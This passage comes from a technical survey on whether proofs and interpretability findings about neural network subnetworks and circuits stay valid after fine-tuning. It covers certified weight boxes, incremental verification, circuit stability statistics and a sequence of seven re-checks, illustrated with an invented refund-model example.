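- Freeze the subnetwork, prove the property for a set of inputs to it, and show that training elsewhere keeps its inputs in that set.

### A region of weights that keeps the property

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from a trained model with weights θ and a score φ(θ, x, y) for how badly the model does on input x with correct answer y. In their experiments φ is based on accuracy, so it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weight settings that contains θ and satisfies

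E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over the old task's inputs. If δ is 0.1, every weight setting in T gets at least 90% of the old task right.

The set that contains only θ meets this definition but allows no training, so the aim is to find the largest possible set. Because searching over sets of every shape is intractable, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit.

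They find the worst case over a box by calculating with intervals instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit receives the input 2, its weight can be anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], and its bias anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1]. Its output is at least 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 and at most 1.1 × 2 + 0.1 = 2.3. If a second weight with the same limits multiplies that output, the result lies between 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53 and 1.1 × 2.3 = 2.53. A ReLU between the two steps would change nothing, because the whole interval is positive.

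At the end of the network, each class has an interval of possible scores. The worst case puts the correct class at the bottom of its interval and every other class at the top of its own. If the correct class has the interval [3.1, 4.0] and no other class can exceed 2.8, every weight setting in the box classifies the example correctly. If another class can reach 3.3, the calculation guarantees nothing for that example. The share of examples with a guaranteed right answer is a lower limit on the accuracy of every weight setting in the box.

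These bounds are safe but can be wider than necessary, because the calculation does not account for how values depend on each other. Suppose two units copy a value that lies in [1.7, 2.3], and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives [−0.6, 0.6]. This excess width builds up from layer to layer.

To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximise

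size(T) + λ(δ − worst-case average of φ over T)

by gradient steps that move the limits of the box. The multiplier λ grows whenever the worst case exceeds δ, which makes it costly to widen the box further. Accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The search therefore uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and the final certificate uses actual accuracy.

Training then proceeds as usual, except that each step ends by moving any weights that have left the box back into it, which is called projection. If a weight's limits are 0.9 and 1.1 and a step would take it to 1.25, it becomes 1.1. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method, so it would hold even if someone chose the data to cause as much forgetting as possible. To protect several tasks, the weights have to stay where all the tasks' boxes overlap. If one task limits a weight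 to [0.9, 1.1] and another limits it to [1.0, 1.3], the weight has to stay in [1.0, 1.1].

A guarantee about accuracy doesn't ensure that any particular mechanism is preserved. But the definition would also allow a score that measures a subnetwork's output directly, such as one that is 1 if the output leaves a chosen range and 0 otherwise. The interval calculation would then stop at the subnetwork, and the weights after it would need no limits. None of the published experiments uses such a score.

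### From a sample to the whole distribution

The interval calculation runs on a finite set of examples, while the definition refers to an average over all the inputs the old task could produce. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for the difference. For a score between a and b, and N independent examples, the average on the sample must satisfy

sample average ≤ δ − (b − a) √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

for the guarantee to hold with confidence 1 − β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039. To guarantee 90% accuracy on the old task, the worst case on the sample must therefore be at least 93.9%. With 10,000 examples the margin shrinks to about 0.012.

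One margin covers every weight setting in the box, since each example's score is already the worst over the whole box. But the margin is valid only if the examples weren't used to train the model or choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples, yet their pseudocode passes the same dataset to the initial training and to the box search. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the certificates hold for those particular examples but don't justify 95% confidence about new ones. The margin also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

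### Results on digits, objects and text

In the Split-MNIST experiments, a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learned to recognise handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each. The box covered the whole network. When the network was given the task each image belonged to, every method retained the old tasks well. When it had to choose among all the digits seen so far, average accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. The box method remained competitive with elastic weight consolidation and the other baselines, and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

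The guarantee can hold for any future data, but it can leave little room for learning. In the harder setting, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a little data from the second task to estimate which weights that task would need, froze the other 82.5% of the weights, and searched for a box over the rest. Accuracy on the second task rose to 73%. When they judged each weight's importance from the old task alone, the best result was 39%.

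Another version of the method stored old examples and, when learning stalled, used them to calculate a new box around the current weights. This improved accuracy, but it amounts to proving the property again and requires access to the old data.

For Split-CIFAR, which uses photographs of objects, the box covered only the end of the network. According to the main text, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-18 on the first task and only its final linear layer on later ones. The appendix instead describes a small classifier on top of ResNet-18's features. Either way, the convolutional layers stayed fixed while the network learned new tasks. When the task was to tell animals from other things, the method was consistently more accurate than the baselines, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the baselines' actual accuracy.

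In the language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a linear layer on fixed text embeddings from several companies' models to recognise hate speech in one dataset, then updated the layer on five other datasets. They also trained a sentiment classifier on English reviews and updated it on other languages. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original data, though this sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data. The experiments updated only the classifiers and left the language models' weights unchanged.

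Interval bounds are easiest to apply to a single linear layer. Each class has its own weights, so some setting of the weights in the box produces the worst case calculated for an example. With more layers the bounds loosen, and changes to early layers widen them most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may get so little room to change that they are effectively frozen. The method would then give much the same protection as freezing layers from the input up, while letting the weights near the output change a little. Their interval rules also assume activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. Many language models would need different rules because they use GELU or SiLU, which decrease for some negative inputs.

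### InterContiNet

Training inside certified boxes is an older idea. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which gives each task a box inside the previous task's box. It describes each weight by a centre and a radius. To learn a new task, it first trains the centres while keeping them inside the old box. It then sets each radius to the largest value that fits and shrinks the radii until the guaranteed accuracy is high enough. For example, if a weight's old interval is [0.9, 1.1] and its new centre is 1.05, the largest new interval is [1.0, 1.1].

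The user chooses how much of the network's accuracy to guarantee. In one run, the network scored 95.3% on its first task, so a threshold of 95% guarantees that accuracy on that task never falls below 95% of 95.3%, or about 90.5%. A higher threshold gives smaller boxes, which leave less room for later tasks.

The table shows average accuracy on Split-MNIST after five tasks. Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new data.

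| What the network must do | InterContiNet | Elastic weight consolidation | Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two digits, with the task known | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Give one of two labels shared by all tasks | 77.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| Choose among all ten digits | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% |

On photographs, InterContiNet again did about as well as other methods that restrict weight changes. When the task was known, Learning without Forgetting scored 93% compared with InterContiNet's 73%, but it offers no guarantee.

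Actual retention can be much better than the guarantee. In one experiment with a threshold of only 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%. A weak certificate therefore isn't evidence of forgetting, but the next update could still cause forgetting even if retention has been good so far.

InterContiNet looks for a box that is good enough, whereas Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to make the box as large as possible. Wołczyk and colleagues also computed their guarantees on the training set, with no allowance for new examples. They avoided batch normalisation because nobody can predict how its stored averages will change, a problem that can also undermine a frozen subnetwork. Freezing those averages after the first task would remove the problem, but the researchers left that for later work.

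The two papers differ on how often InterContiNet's boxes shrink to almost nothing. Wołczyk and colleagues found that their network could still learn after 20 tasks, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the boxes prone to collapse and the method very sensitive to its settings. They used different networks and settings, so both findings could be right.

### Using an old proof to check new weights

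Unrestricted training may move the network outside any region certified in advance. The property then needs a new proof, but the old one can make the work faster. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the old proof in this way.

IVAN works with verifiers that divide a problem into cases. In the paper's example, a small network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the property is that its output plus 14 never falls below zero. An analyser calculates a lower bound on that quantity by replacing each ReLU with a simpler shape that contains it. For the original network, the first bound is −7, which leaves the property undecided because the replacement shapes allow values that the real network can't produce. The verifier therefore picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where that ReLU's input is negative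 and one where it isn't. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the bound is tighter. The verifier keeps splitting unsolved cases until it has proved every case or found a real input that breaks the property.

IVAN records these splits as a specification tree. The whole problem is at the root, each split creates two branches, and the proof is complete when the analyser has solved every case at the tips. In this example, checking the original network took nine analyser calls. Starting from scratch on an updated network with slightly different weights takes the same nine calls, while starting from the five cases at the tips of the old tree skips the four that failed last time. IVAN also removes splits that helped little and puts the most useful ones first, which here leaves three tips and therefore three calls.

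IVAN's geometric mean speedup over checking from scratch was 2.4 times on image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 3.8 times on ACAS-XU, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The largest speedup was 43 times.

IVAN's analyser recalculates every bound with the new weights instead of assuming that the property has survived, and the result can be a proof or a counterexample. If an old case no longer gives a tight enough bound, the verifier splits it further. The old proof affects only the order of the work, so a poor match between the networks slows verification but can't produce a false certificate.

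The tree refers to particular ReLUs, so the new network must have the same architecture. The tree is also most useful when the weights have changed little. Ugare and colleagues proved that the old and new trees are identical for sufficiently small changes, and observed similar trees after practical updates such as quantisation. A long fine-tuning run could change the network much more. Even with a speedup of several times, a network with R ReLUs can still have up to 2ᴿ cases. Good choices of splits avoid most of these cases in small networks, but no known choice makes verification practical for a large language model.

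Some recent tools with similar names solve a different problem. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses facts from one check to speed up another check of the same network with different properties or inputs. Those facts concern fixed weights, so the method isn't designed for checking updated weights.

### Keeping a frozen subnetwork's inputs in a proved set

A frozen subnetwork can have a certificate that never needs repeating, as long as the certificate is about the subnetwork's own inputs. Using h for the upstream part and g for the frozen subnetwork, as before, let U be a set of values that g might receive, X the set of network inputs of interest, and h′ the upstream part after training. The argument is:

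1. For every u in U, g(u) has the property.
2. For every x in X, h′(x) is in U.
3. Therefore, for every x in X, g(h′(x)) has the property.

Freezing g keeps the proof about U permanently valid. An update can change only whether h′(x) is in U, so that is the only thing to check afterwards.

The choice of U decides how useful this is. For example, suppose later layers treat any output above 0.5 from the frozen unit ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) as "yes". If U contains only exact bits, almost any training upstream will move the inputs outside it. But the unit also gives the right answer when each input is within 0.2 of a bit, because the output is then at most 0.4 when the answer should be "no" and at least 0.6 when it should be "yes". If U includes all of these inputs, training can move each input up to 0.2 from its exact bit without requiring a new proof.

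If the inputs leave U, the certificate no longer applies, but the property may still hold. Scaling h1 by 1.5, as in the earlier example, moves an input outside U, but all four answers are still right with this cutoff.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, applied this reasoning to whole networks. They start from an old proof that gives a set of possible values after each layer, S₁ to Sₙ. Each layer maps every value in one set into the next, and the last set contains only safe outputs. If the inputs change but the weights don't, it is enough to show that at some layer the values all fall inside that layer's old set, because the rest of the old proof then applies. Training upstream of a frozen subnetwork likewise changes the subnetwork's inputs but not its weights.

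Their worked example shows why the check may need a more precise method than the original proof. Two inputs originally lie between −1 and 1, and the old proof bounds a unit two layers later between 0 and 12. When the upper limit on both inputs rises to 1.1, a simple interval calculation gives the unit a maximum of 12.4, which is outside the old bounds. An exact calculation gives 6.2, which is within them. Exact methods are too slow for a whole large network, but this check covers only two layers.

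A limit on how much a network's output changes with its input can also extend an old proof to new inputs. Suppose the old proof puts the output between 1 and 8, any output from −10 to 10 is safe, and the output changes by at most 100 times the change in the input. If every new input is within 0.02 of one the proof covered, the output can change by at most 2, so it stays between −1 and 10, within the safe range.

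When the weights inside the verified part change as well, Cheng and Yan check separately that each new layer maps every value in the old set before it into the old set after it. These checks can run in parallel. If one layer fails, they enlarge the set after that layer and follow it forward to see whether it fits inside a later old set. If it never does, they have to verify much of the network again, and in the worst case all of it.

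They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. Checking the same network on a wider set of inputs took 0.2% to 5.3% of the time of the original proof. Checking networks with changed weights took 4% to 38%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks.

However, Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutions, because the available tools couldn't handle the whole network, and they kept the convolutions fixed during fine-tuning. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a subnetwork's inputs stay within the set covered by the proof when earlier layers are trained. They chose that set by recording the smallest and largest input values on their data and adding a buffer. A new camera image could produce values outside that range, so the car needed a monitor to detect this.

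Such a monitor can replace the proof about h′ if the system has a safe way to respond. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks that a language model writes from a specification, warns that these networks fail silently outside their stated inputs and recommends supplying the input limits and a guard with each one. A guard works after any amount of upstream training, but it only detects bad inputs. If an update moves most of the subnetwork's inputs out of U, the guard will reject most of them, which keeps the subnetwork safe but makes it useless.

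Interval bounds over weights could supply the missing proof in advance. One could limit the upstream weights to a box during training, bound every value that h′ could produce from a given input, and choose the box so that all those values stay in U. The frozen subnetwork would then keep its property throughout training. This would be easier than bounding the network's final output, because the intervals need to pass through only the layers before the subnetwork. Nobody appears to have tried this on a subnetwork found by circuit analysis.

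### How often new values fall inside an old set

Some evidence about this comes from research on a simpler problem, in which the weights stay fixed and the input varies. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, proved that a set of values at a middle layer always leads to the right answer, then counted how often the possible values from another altered version of the same image fell inside that set. When those values did, the verifier could skip the remaining layers.

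The success rate varied from 0% to almost 99%, depending on the network and the method. It was generally higher in later layers and in networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, it was essentially zero in the main tests. Reusing proofs at two fixed layers made verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but up to 14% slower where the values rarely fit, because checking for a fit takes time.

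Das and colleagues attribute the failures to a trade-off that also applies to U. A set must be large to contain many different cases, but a larger set leaves more ReLUs that could be either on or off, each of which loosens the bounds on later layers. Once the set is large enough, the verifier can no longer prove the property. If changing the image alone often moves values out of a proved set, fine-tuning may too, although it moves them differently and nobody has compared the two. The largest network in Das and colleagues' work had 8,448 neurons.

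### What a certified circuit guarantees

Certificates for circuits don't yet use any of these methods. To certify circuits in small image models, Hadad and colleagues start with a set of images and allow every pixel to change by a small amount. For every image z in the resulting region, their first guarantee is

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where G(z) is the full model's output and C(z) is the output of the circuit with everything outside it held at constant values. To prove this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same image, then use a standard verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

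Another guarantee covers the values used to replace the rest of the network, because a circuit that works with zeros may fail with averages. Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit stays close to the full model for all the replacement values that a region of images can produce. They can also prove that a circuit contains no unnecessary group of components. Testing components one at a time isn't enough, because two components may cancel each other out, so removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both doesn't.

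These proofs make a large practical difference for a fixed network. When Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits by testing sampled images, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the results, depending on the dataset, matched the model across the whole region. All the circuits from the provable search matched it, and they were only slightly larger. The provable search averaged 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took less than a second.

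The certificate applies to only one set of weights because it is stated for C and G with specific weights. Freezing the circuit's weights and the constants keeps C(z) fixed, but training the rest of the network can still change G(z), so the certificate may no longer hold. If G(z) changes by at most η anywhere in the region, then by the triangle inequality C(z) and the updated G(z) differ by at most δ + η. For example, a circuit certified to within 0.2 of the original model is within 0.5 of an updated model whose outputs have changed by at most 0.3. This bound requires a proof that the update changes G(z) by at most η throughout the region.

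The guarantee about replacement values is more fragile, because training changes which values the rest of the network can produce. A circuit may also stop being minimal if the updated model no longer needs one of its components. In principle, a verifier could represent each weight in the joined network as an interval and certify a circuit for all weights within those intervals. The bounds would have to cover changes to both the weights and the inputs, so they would probably be looser than bounds that cover only one.

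### Certificates for language models

The largest models with certified changes to their weights have billions of parameters, but the certificates cover only the output layer. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) certifies sets of weights that can be deleted or flipped in sign, in any combination, without changing the model's prediction. The proof bounds how much these edits can change two tokens' scores and compares the combined change with the gap between the scores. For example, if the predicted token leads a competitor by 3, and the edits can lower its score by at most 1.2 and raise the competitor's by at most 1.5, the competitor can't overtake it.

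In OLMoE-1B-7B, the signs of 27,550 output weights can change in any combination without altering the predictions on the text used to construct the set. Based on a test with 8,192 new pieces of text, the chance that any combination would alter a required prediction on new text was at most about 0.2% to 0.3%, depending on how the model stored its intermediate values. SmolLM2-1.7B has a similar set of 21,874 weights. However, the method selects weights that hardly matter to the predictions, so training on a new task would probably need to change others.

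Eamaz and Soltanalian explain that they can't simply certify each layer of an ordinary network in the same way and combine the results, because edits to one layer can preserve the model's answers but still change the inputs to the next layer, whose check assumed the old values. Cheng and Yan's layer-by-layer method avoids this problem because each check covers every value in a set, including values the original network never produced. Having to cover the whole set also makes the method hard to scale.

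Other certificates for language models restrict the update instead of the behaviour. The method in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) lets a developer prove that an update is small, sparse or low-rank without revealing the weights. In a test on GPT-2, checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Such a proof could be combined with a certified box, because any update smaller than the distance from the original weights to the box's nearest edge stays inside the box. But a box usually leaves very little room for the most important weights, so the permitted update might be tiny. The paper also gives a Lipschitz bound on the change in the outputs, but this bound can overestimate the change.

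Statistical certificates scale much further because they need only the models' answers. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, studied updates to models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect. After training, an auditor runs the original and updated models on other inputs, counts how often their decisions differ, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate, called leakage, that holds with a stated confidence.

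Ordinary LoRA updates changed many decisions outside their declared inputs. For updates that taught a subject or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were on the declared inputs. One medical update raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points but changed 9.9% of the model's decisions on them. A certificate for minimum accuracy, like those of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, would allow all of those changes.

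Training the model to keep its old decisions on unlabelled prompts reduced leakage enough to certify a limit of 5% with a few hundred to a few thousand test inputs. Across 256 trained models, leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the KL divergence between the old and new models on inputs outside the declared set. This is stronger support for KL divergence as an indicator of damage than the forgetting studies gave, probably in part because the divergence was measured on the inputs where the damage would occur.

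These certificates apply to the whole model's decisions on one distribution of inputs, so a subnetwork could change completely without affecting them. They also work only for tasks where answers are easy to compare, such as multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model had not been updated, and none of the updates could be certified.

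## What checking a subnetwork again would require

For large language models, no existing proof covers the effects of training that could change a circuit or its inputs. After such training, someone has to repeat the experiments on the new weights and compare the results with the old ones. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed.

### How much results vary on an unchanged model

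Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year, and matching a verb to a singular or plural noun. They drew 100 samples with replacement from each set of prompts, so each sample repeated some prompts and left out others. They ran the whole circuit search on every sample.

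Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561 across models and tasks, even though both circuits in each pair came from the same model. At that similarity, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges.

The variation begins with the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's exact effect on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based estimate that many searches use, it often exceeded the mean. A search averages these noisy scores and applies a cutoff, so a small change in the prompts can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

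The circuit found also depends on the search settings. On the later-year task, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only about 3 edges, yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Comparing an old circuit with a new one therefore makes sense only if both searches used the same settings.

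Circuits agreed more in other tests, with an average similarity of 0.790 across new sets of similar prompts and 0.799 across paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. They also note that their measure counts all edges equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its minor edges vary.

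A difference between the circuits found before and after fine-tuning is evidence of change only if it exceeds the usual difference between repeated searches on the old model. Suppose those searches usually give circuits with a similarity of 0.60 to 0.80. A similarity of 0.65 between the old and new models' circuits is then no evidence of change, while 0.40 is good evidence that something is different. The new model needs repeated searches too. If its circuits have a similarity of only about 0.40 to each other, fine-tuning may have made the circuit harder to identify without replacing it.

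Few existing comparisons can be judged this way. For example, Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads in Llama-7B, and 18 of them were missing from each arithmetic model's circuit. Repeating the search on Llama-7B with other prompts would show how many heads go missing without any fine-tuning.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to separate a circuit's stable components from the unstable ones. It works with any search method:

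1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 60%, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Mark a component "in" if it appears in more than, say, 95% of runs, allowing for sampling error. Mark it "out" if it is absent from more than 95%. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the final circuit.

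The method guarantees that every component marked "in" or "out" keeps that status after up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example. If p is the deletion probability and τ is the threshold, then

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one change. Raising p to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 changes, but each search then uses only about 10 of every 1,000 examples. Guarantees that cover many changes therefore need large datasets. Each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

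Leaving out the undecided components seems to do little harm. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits for three tasks matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the weights, so it no longer applies once the model is updated. It also doesn't show that the model needs the circuit, or that each component does what researchers think it does. But running the method on the model before and after the update would make the two circuits easier to compare. A component that goes from "in" to undecided may just have been close to the threshold. One that drops from appearing in 98% of runs to 3% has almost certainly changed in importance, because the guarantee rules out a small difference in the examples as the cause.

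### Seven checks in order

Before the update, researchers should save the old model, the test prompts and the values that enter and leave the subnetwork. They should also repeat their measurements on the old model and decide what result will count as a failure, because deciding this afterwards makes it too easy to explain away a bad result.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
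| List changed weights and incoming paths | Whether exact preservation is guaranteed | How much a change matters |
| Measure input drift | Different values reaching the subnetwork | Drift on prompts outside the sample |
| Run the old circuit alone in the new model | Loss of the circuit's ability to do the task | Whether the full model still uses it |
| Search for the circuit afresh | Components that became more or less important | Changes in what a component does |
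| Disable the old circuit | Whether the model can do without it | Continued use of a circuit that has a backup |
| Patch between the old and new models | Changes in the information a component carries | New roles on other inputs |
| Test inputs from the new training data | New roles in the new task | New roles elsewhere |

The list of changes should include adapters and normalisation. If nothing in the subnetwork or upstream of it has changed, researchers can skip measuring drift and disable the subnetwork to test whether later layers still use its output in the same way. If the later layers and every route around the subnetwork are also unchanged, they need no further checks. If anything in the subnetwork or upstream of it has changed, they need to measure drift.

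To measure drift, researchers run the saved prompts through the original and further-trained models and record what reaches the subnetwork. Running the old subnetwork on the new inputs isolates the effect of input drift, and running the new subnetwork on the old inputs isolates the effect of changes to its own weights. If the change in output stays within the limit set beforehand, the old description of the subnetwork still fits these prompts, however large the drift is. If it doesn't, the description needs correcting, and the later checks will help show how.

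Prakash and colleagues provide a good way to test the old circuit on its own. They compared their circuit with ten random circuits that had the same number of heads at each token position. If the old circuit does no better than random ones, it has failed, and the next step is to find out what replaced it. If it still does well, it goes on to the next check.

The new search should use the same settings as the old one. The overlap between the old and new circuits should then be compared with the overlap between circuits from repeated searches on the old model, and with the overlap expected by chance. If the old and new circuits overlap as much as two circuits from the old model do, there is no evidence of change. If they overlap less, the remaining checks should examine the components that changed most consistently.

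Disabling the old circuit shows whether the model can do the task without it. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) sets a strict standard for circuits inside a fine-tuned adapter. The learned behaviour must disappear on every held-out prompt when the circuit is disabled, and the circuit must produce the behaviour as well as the intact model does when the rest of the adapter is disabled. The test is inconclusive unless the intact model shows the behaviour often enough. Requiring the behaviour to disappear completely makes sense if the model didn't have it before fine-tuning. On yes-or-no questions, a model with no working circuit would still be right about half the time, so the standard should be a fall to chance accuracy.

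If the model still performs well with the circuit disabled, researchers can search for a backup. The circuit has to stay disabled during this search because, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) explains, a search on the intact model may give backup heads little weight. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found in each of four models and searched again. The new circuits had near-zero faithfulness, which is evidence against a strong, compact backup. The search could still miss a backup spread thinly over many components.

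Patching in the circuit's output from a prompt with the opposite answer can help show which route the intact model uses. A backup that responds to a missing signal is less likely to take over, because the patch replaces the signal instead of removing it. If the answer changes as predicted, the model is using the circuit. This test also needs controls. In *Circuit Condensation*, the intervention changed the answer as predicted in 93% of cases, compared with 3% for a random set of the same size and 0% for a deliberately false hypothesis.

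Copying activations between the old and new models tests whether each component still carries information that the other model can use. Prakash and colleagues also repeated their tests of the role of each group of components in the fine-tuned models, using ten new samples of prompts. A component passes if it has about the same effect as before. If it fails, a claim about its role should be withdrawn, even if the circuit as a whole still works.

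The last check repeats the disabling and patching on prompts from the new training data. If disabling the circuit now harms the new task more than disabling random components does, the circuit may have a new role, but this is convincing only if the old model could already do part of that task without the circuit. Whether or not the role is new, later edits to the circuit will probably have side effects on the new task.

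Some circuits are small enough to test more thoroughly. *Circuit Condensation* uses additional training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. It then tests every subset of edges in 19 of the smaller circuits, 5,952 combinations in total. In the worst case, a circuit had 12 edges when 3 were enough. Because the additional training also updates the model, earlier findings about other parts of the model would need checking again.

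### How many tests are enough

If a model fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a subnetwork passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. That limit is about 0.1% for 3,000 tests and about 1% for 300. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% would take about 4,700 tests in total with only that one failure.

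The rule works only if the tests are drawn at random from the inputs that the claim covers. If 3,000 prompts are made by putting different names into 15 sentence templates, and failures depend on the sentence structure and not on the names, the prompts are closer to 15 independent tests than to 3,000. Fifteen tests without a failure allow a failure rate of up to 18%. The limit also applies only to the kind of failure that the tests measured, such as wrong answers.

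### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A shop's language model checks whether a refund request arrives within 30 days of purchase. Researchers find a circuit of 20 attention heads that compares the two dates, and the shop uses the circuit's output to record why the model refused a refund. The shop then trains LoRA adapters on conversations about its new loyalty scheme. The model still passes the old behavioural test on all 3,000 prompts, so its error rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1%. The researchers still check the circuit, because the shop's records depend on it and not just on the model's answers.

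| Check | Old model | New model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | – | Adapters in every attention layer | No guarantee, so measure drift |
| Effect of input drift on the circuit's output | – | 4% of the gap between "yes" and "no" | Below the 10% limit, so continue |
| Accuracy of the old circuit alone | 97% | 96% (random circuits: 49–53%) | The circuit still works, so continue |
| Fresh search | Repeated searches overlap by 0.60–0.80 | Overlap with the old circuits is 0.45 | More than noise, so test whether the model needs the old circuit |
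| Accuracy with the old circuit disabled | 55% | 97% | Fails: the model can do without the circuit |
| Answers changed by patching in the opposite signal | 91% | 6% | Fails: the model hardly uses the circuit |
| Loyalty-scheme answers changed by disabling the circuit | 1% | 1% | No sign of a new role |

The researchers also copy the 20 heads' outputs from the new model into the old one, and the old model still answers 99% of prompts correctly. The heads therefore still compute what they did before, but the new model now gets its answers mostly in another way.

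Every answer is right, and the circuit's output still agrees with the model's decisions on ordinary prompts, so the shop's records look correct. But if the new route makes a mistake on an unusual date, the records may show a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Editing the circuit to change the 30-day limit would also have almost no effect. The researchers should withdraw the claim that the model relies on this circuit, then disable the circuit and search for the route the model now uses. Until they have verified that route, the shop shouldn't use the circuit to explain refusals.

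### Which updates should trigger which checks

Running every check after every update would take a lot of compute, mainly because it includes a new search for the circuit. Comparing weights doesn't require running the model. Testing the old circuit and ten random ones on 500 prompts takes 5,500 runs. An exact circuit search takes two runs per edge per prompt, so searching 10,000 edges with 100 prompts would take 2 million runs. Gradient-based searches take far less compute but are noisier.

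Measuring the noise may take less computation than it seems. Anani and colleagues repeated their search 1,000 times with about 2.4 times the computation of a single search, because they stored the results for each example and reused them. The same approach should work for any search that scores each prompt separately and then averages the scores.

The type of update is a useful guide to how much checking is needed. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and making quick spot checks after quantisation. Merging an already tested adapter requires very little further checking, since almost exactly the same probes failed before and after merging. In a smaller test, Duan found that probes reading the model's response lost more AUC on average than probes reading the prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030). A retest should therefore use the same tokens as the monitor in use.

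Duan also found a way to predict which probes are likely to fail before testing any of them on the updated model, using facts such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how well its two classes were separated. For types of update the predictor had never seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. When 30% of the probes could be retested, choosing them with the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large failures than simpler methods did. For an unseen model, the predictor was barely better than the table, at 0.67 compared with 0.64, but the study had only two models to learn from. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide what to test first, not to replace testing.

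Predictions of how circuits will change have less evidence behind them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) followed circuits in Mistral-7B during fine-tuning. Circuits changed more when a larger share of the training data conflicted with what the model had learned, and attention circuits changed much more than MLP circuits. Larger datasets made circuits more robust, so the number of training examples alone is a poor reason to expect damage. The effect of conflicting data fits what Chhabra and colleagues saw when they trained GPT-2 small on wrong answers. *Beyond Static Interpretability* predicted circuits for Mistral-7B that were closer to the fully fine-tuned model's circuit than those found by analyzing the original weights. Such predictions could help researchers decide where to look, but researchers would still have to test what they found.

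The evidence suggests roughly the following policy, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Update | Checks to start with |
|---|---|
| Merging an adapter that has already been checked | Compare answers on a small sample |
| Quantisation | Old behavioural test, with spot checks of probes and drift |
| Training only layers above the circuit | Disabling, patching and inputs from the new data |
| Fine-tuning on a different task | Everything except the fresh search, which follows if any check fails |
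| Fine-tuning that changes the right answers on the circuit's own task | All seven checks |
| Retraining from scratch | A completely new analysis |

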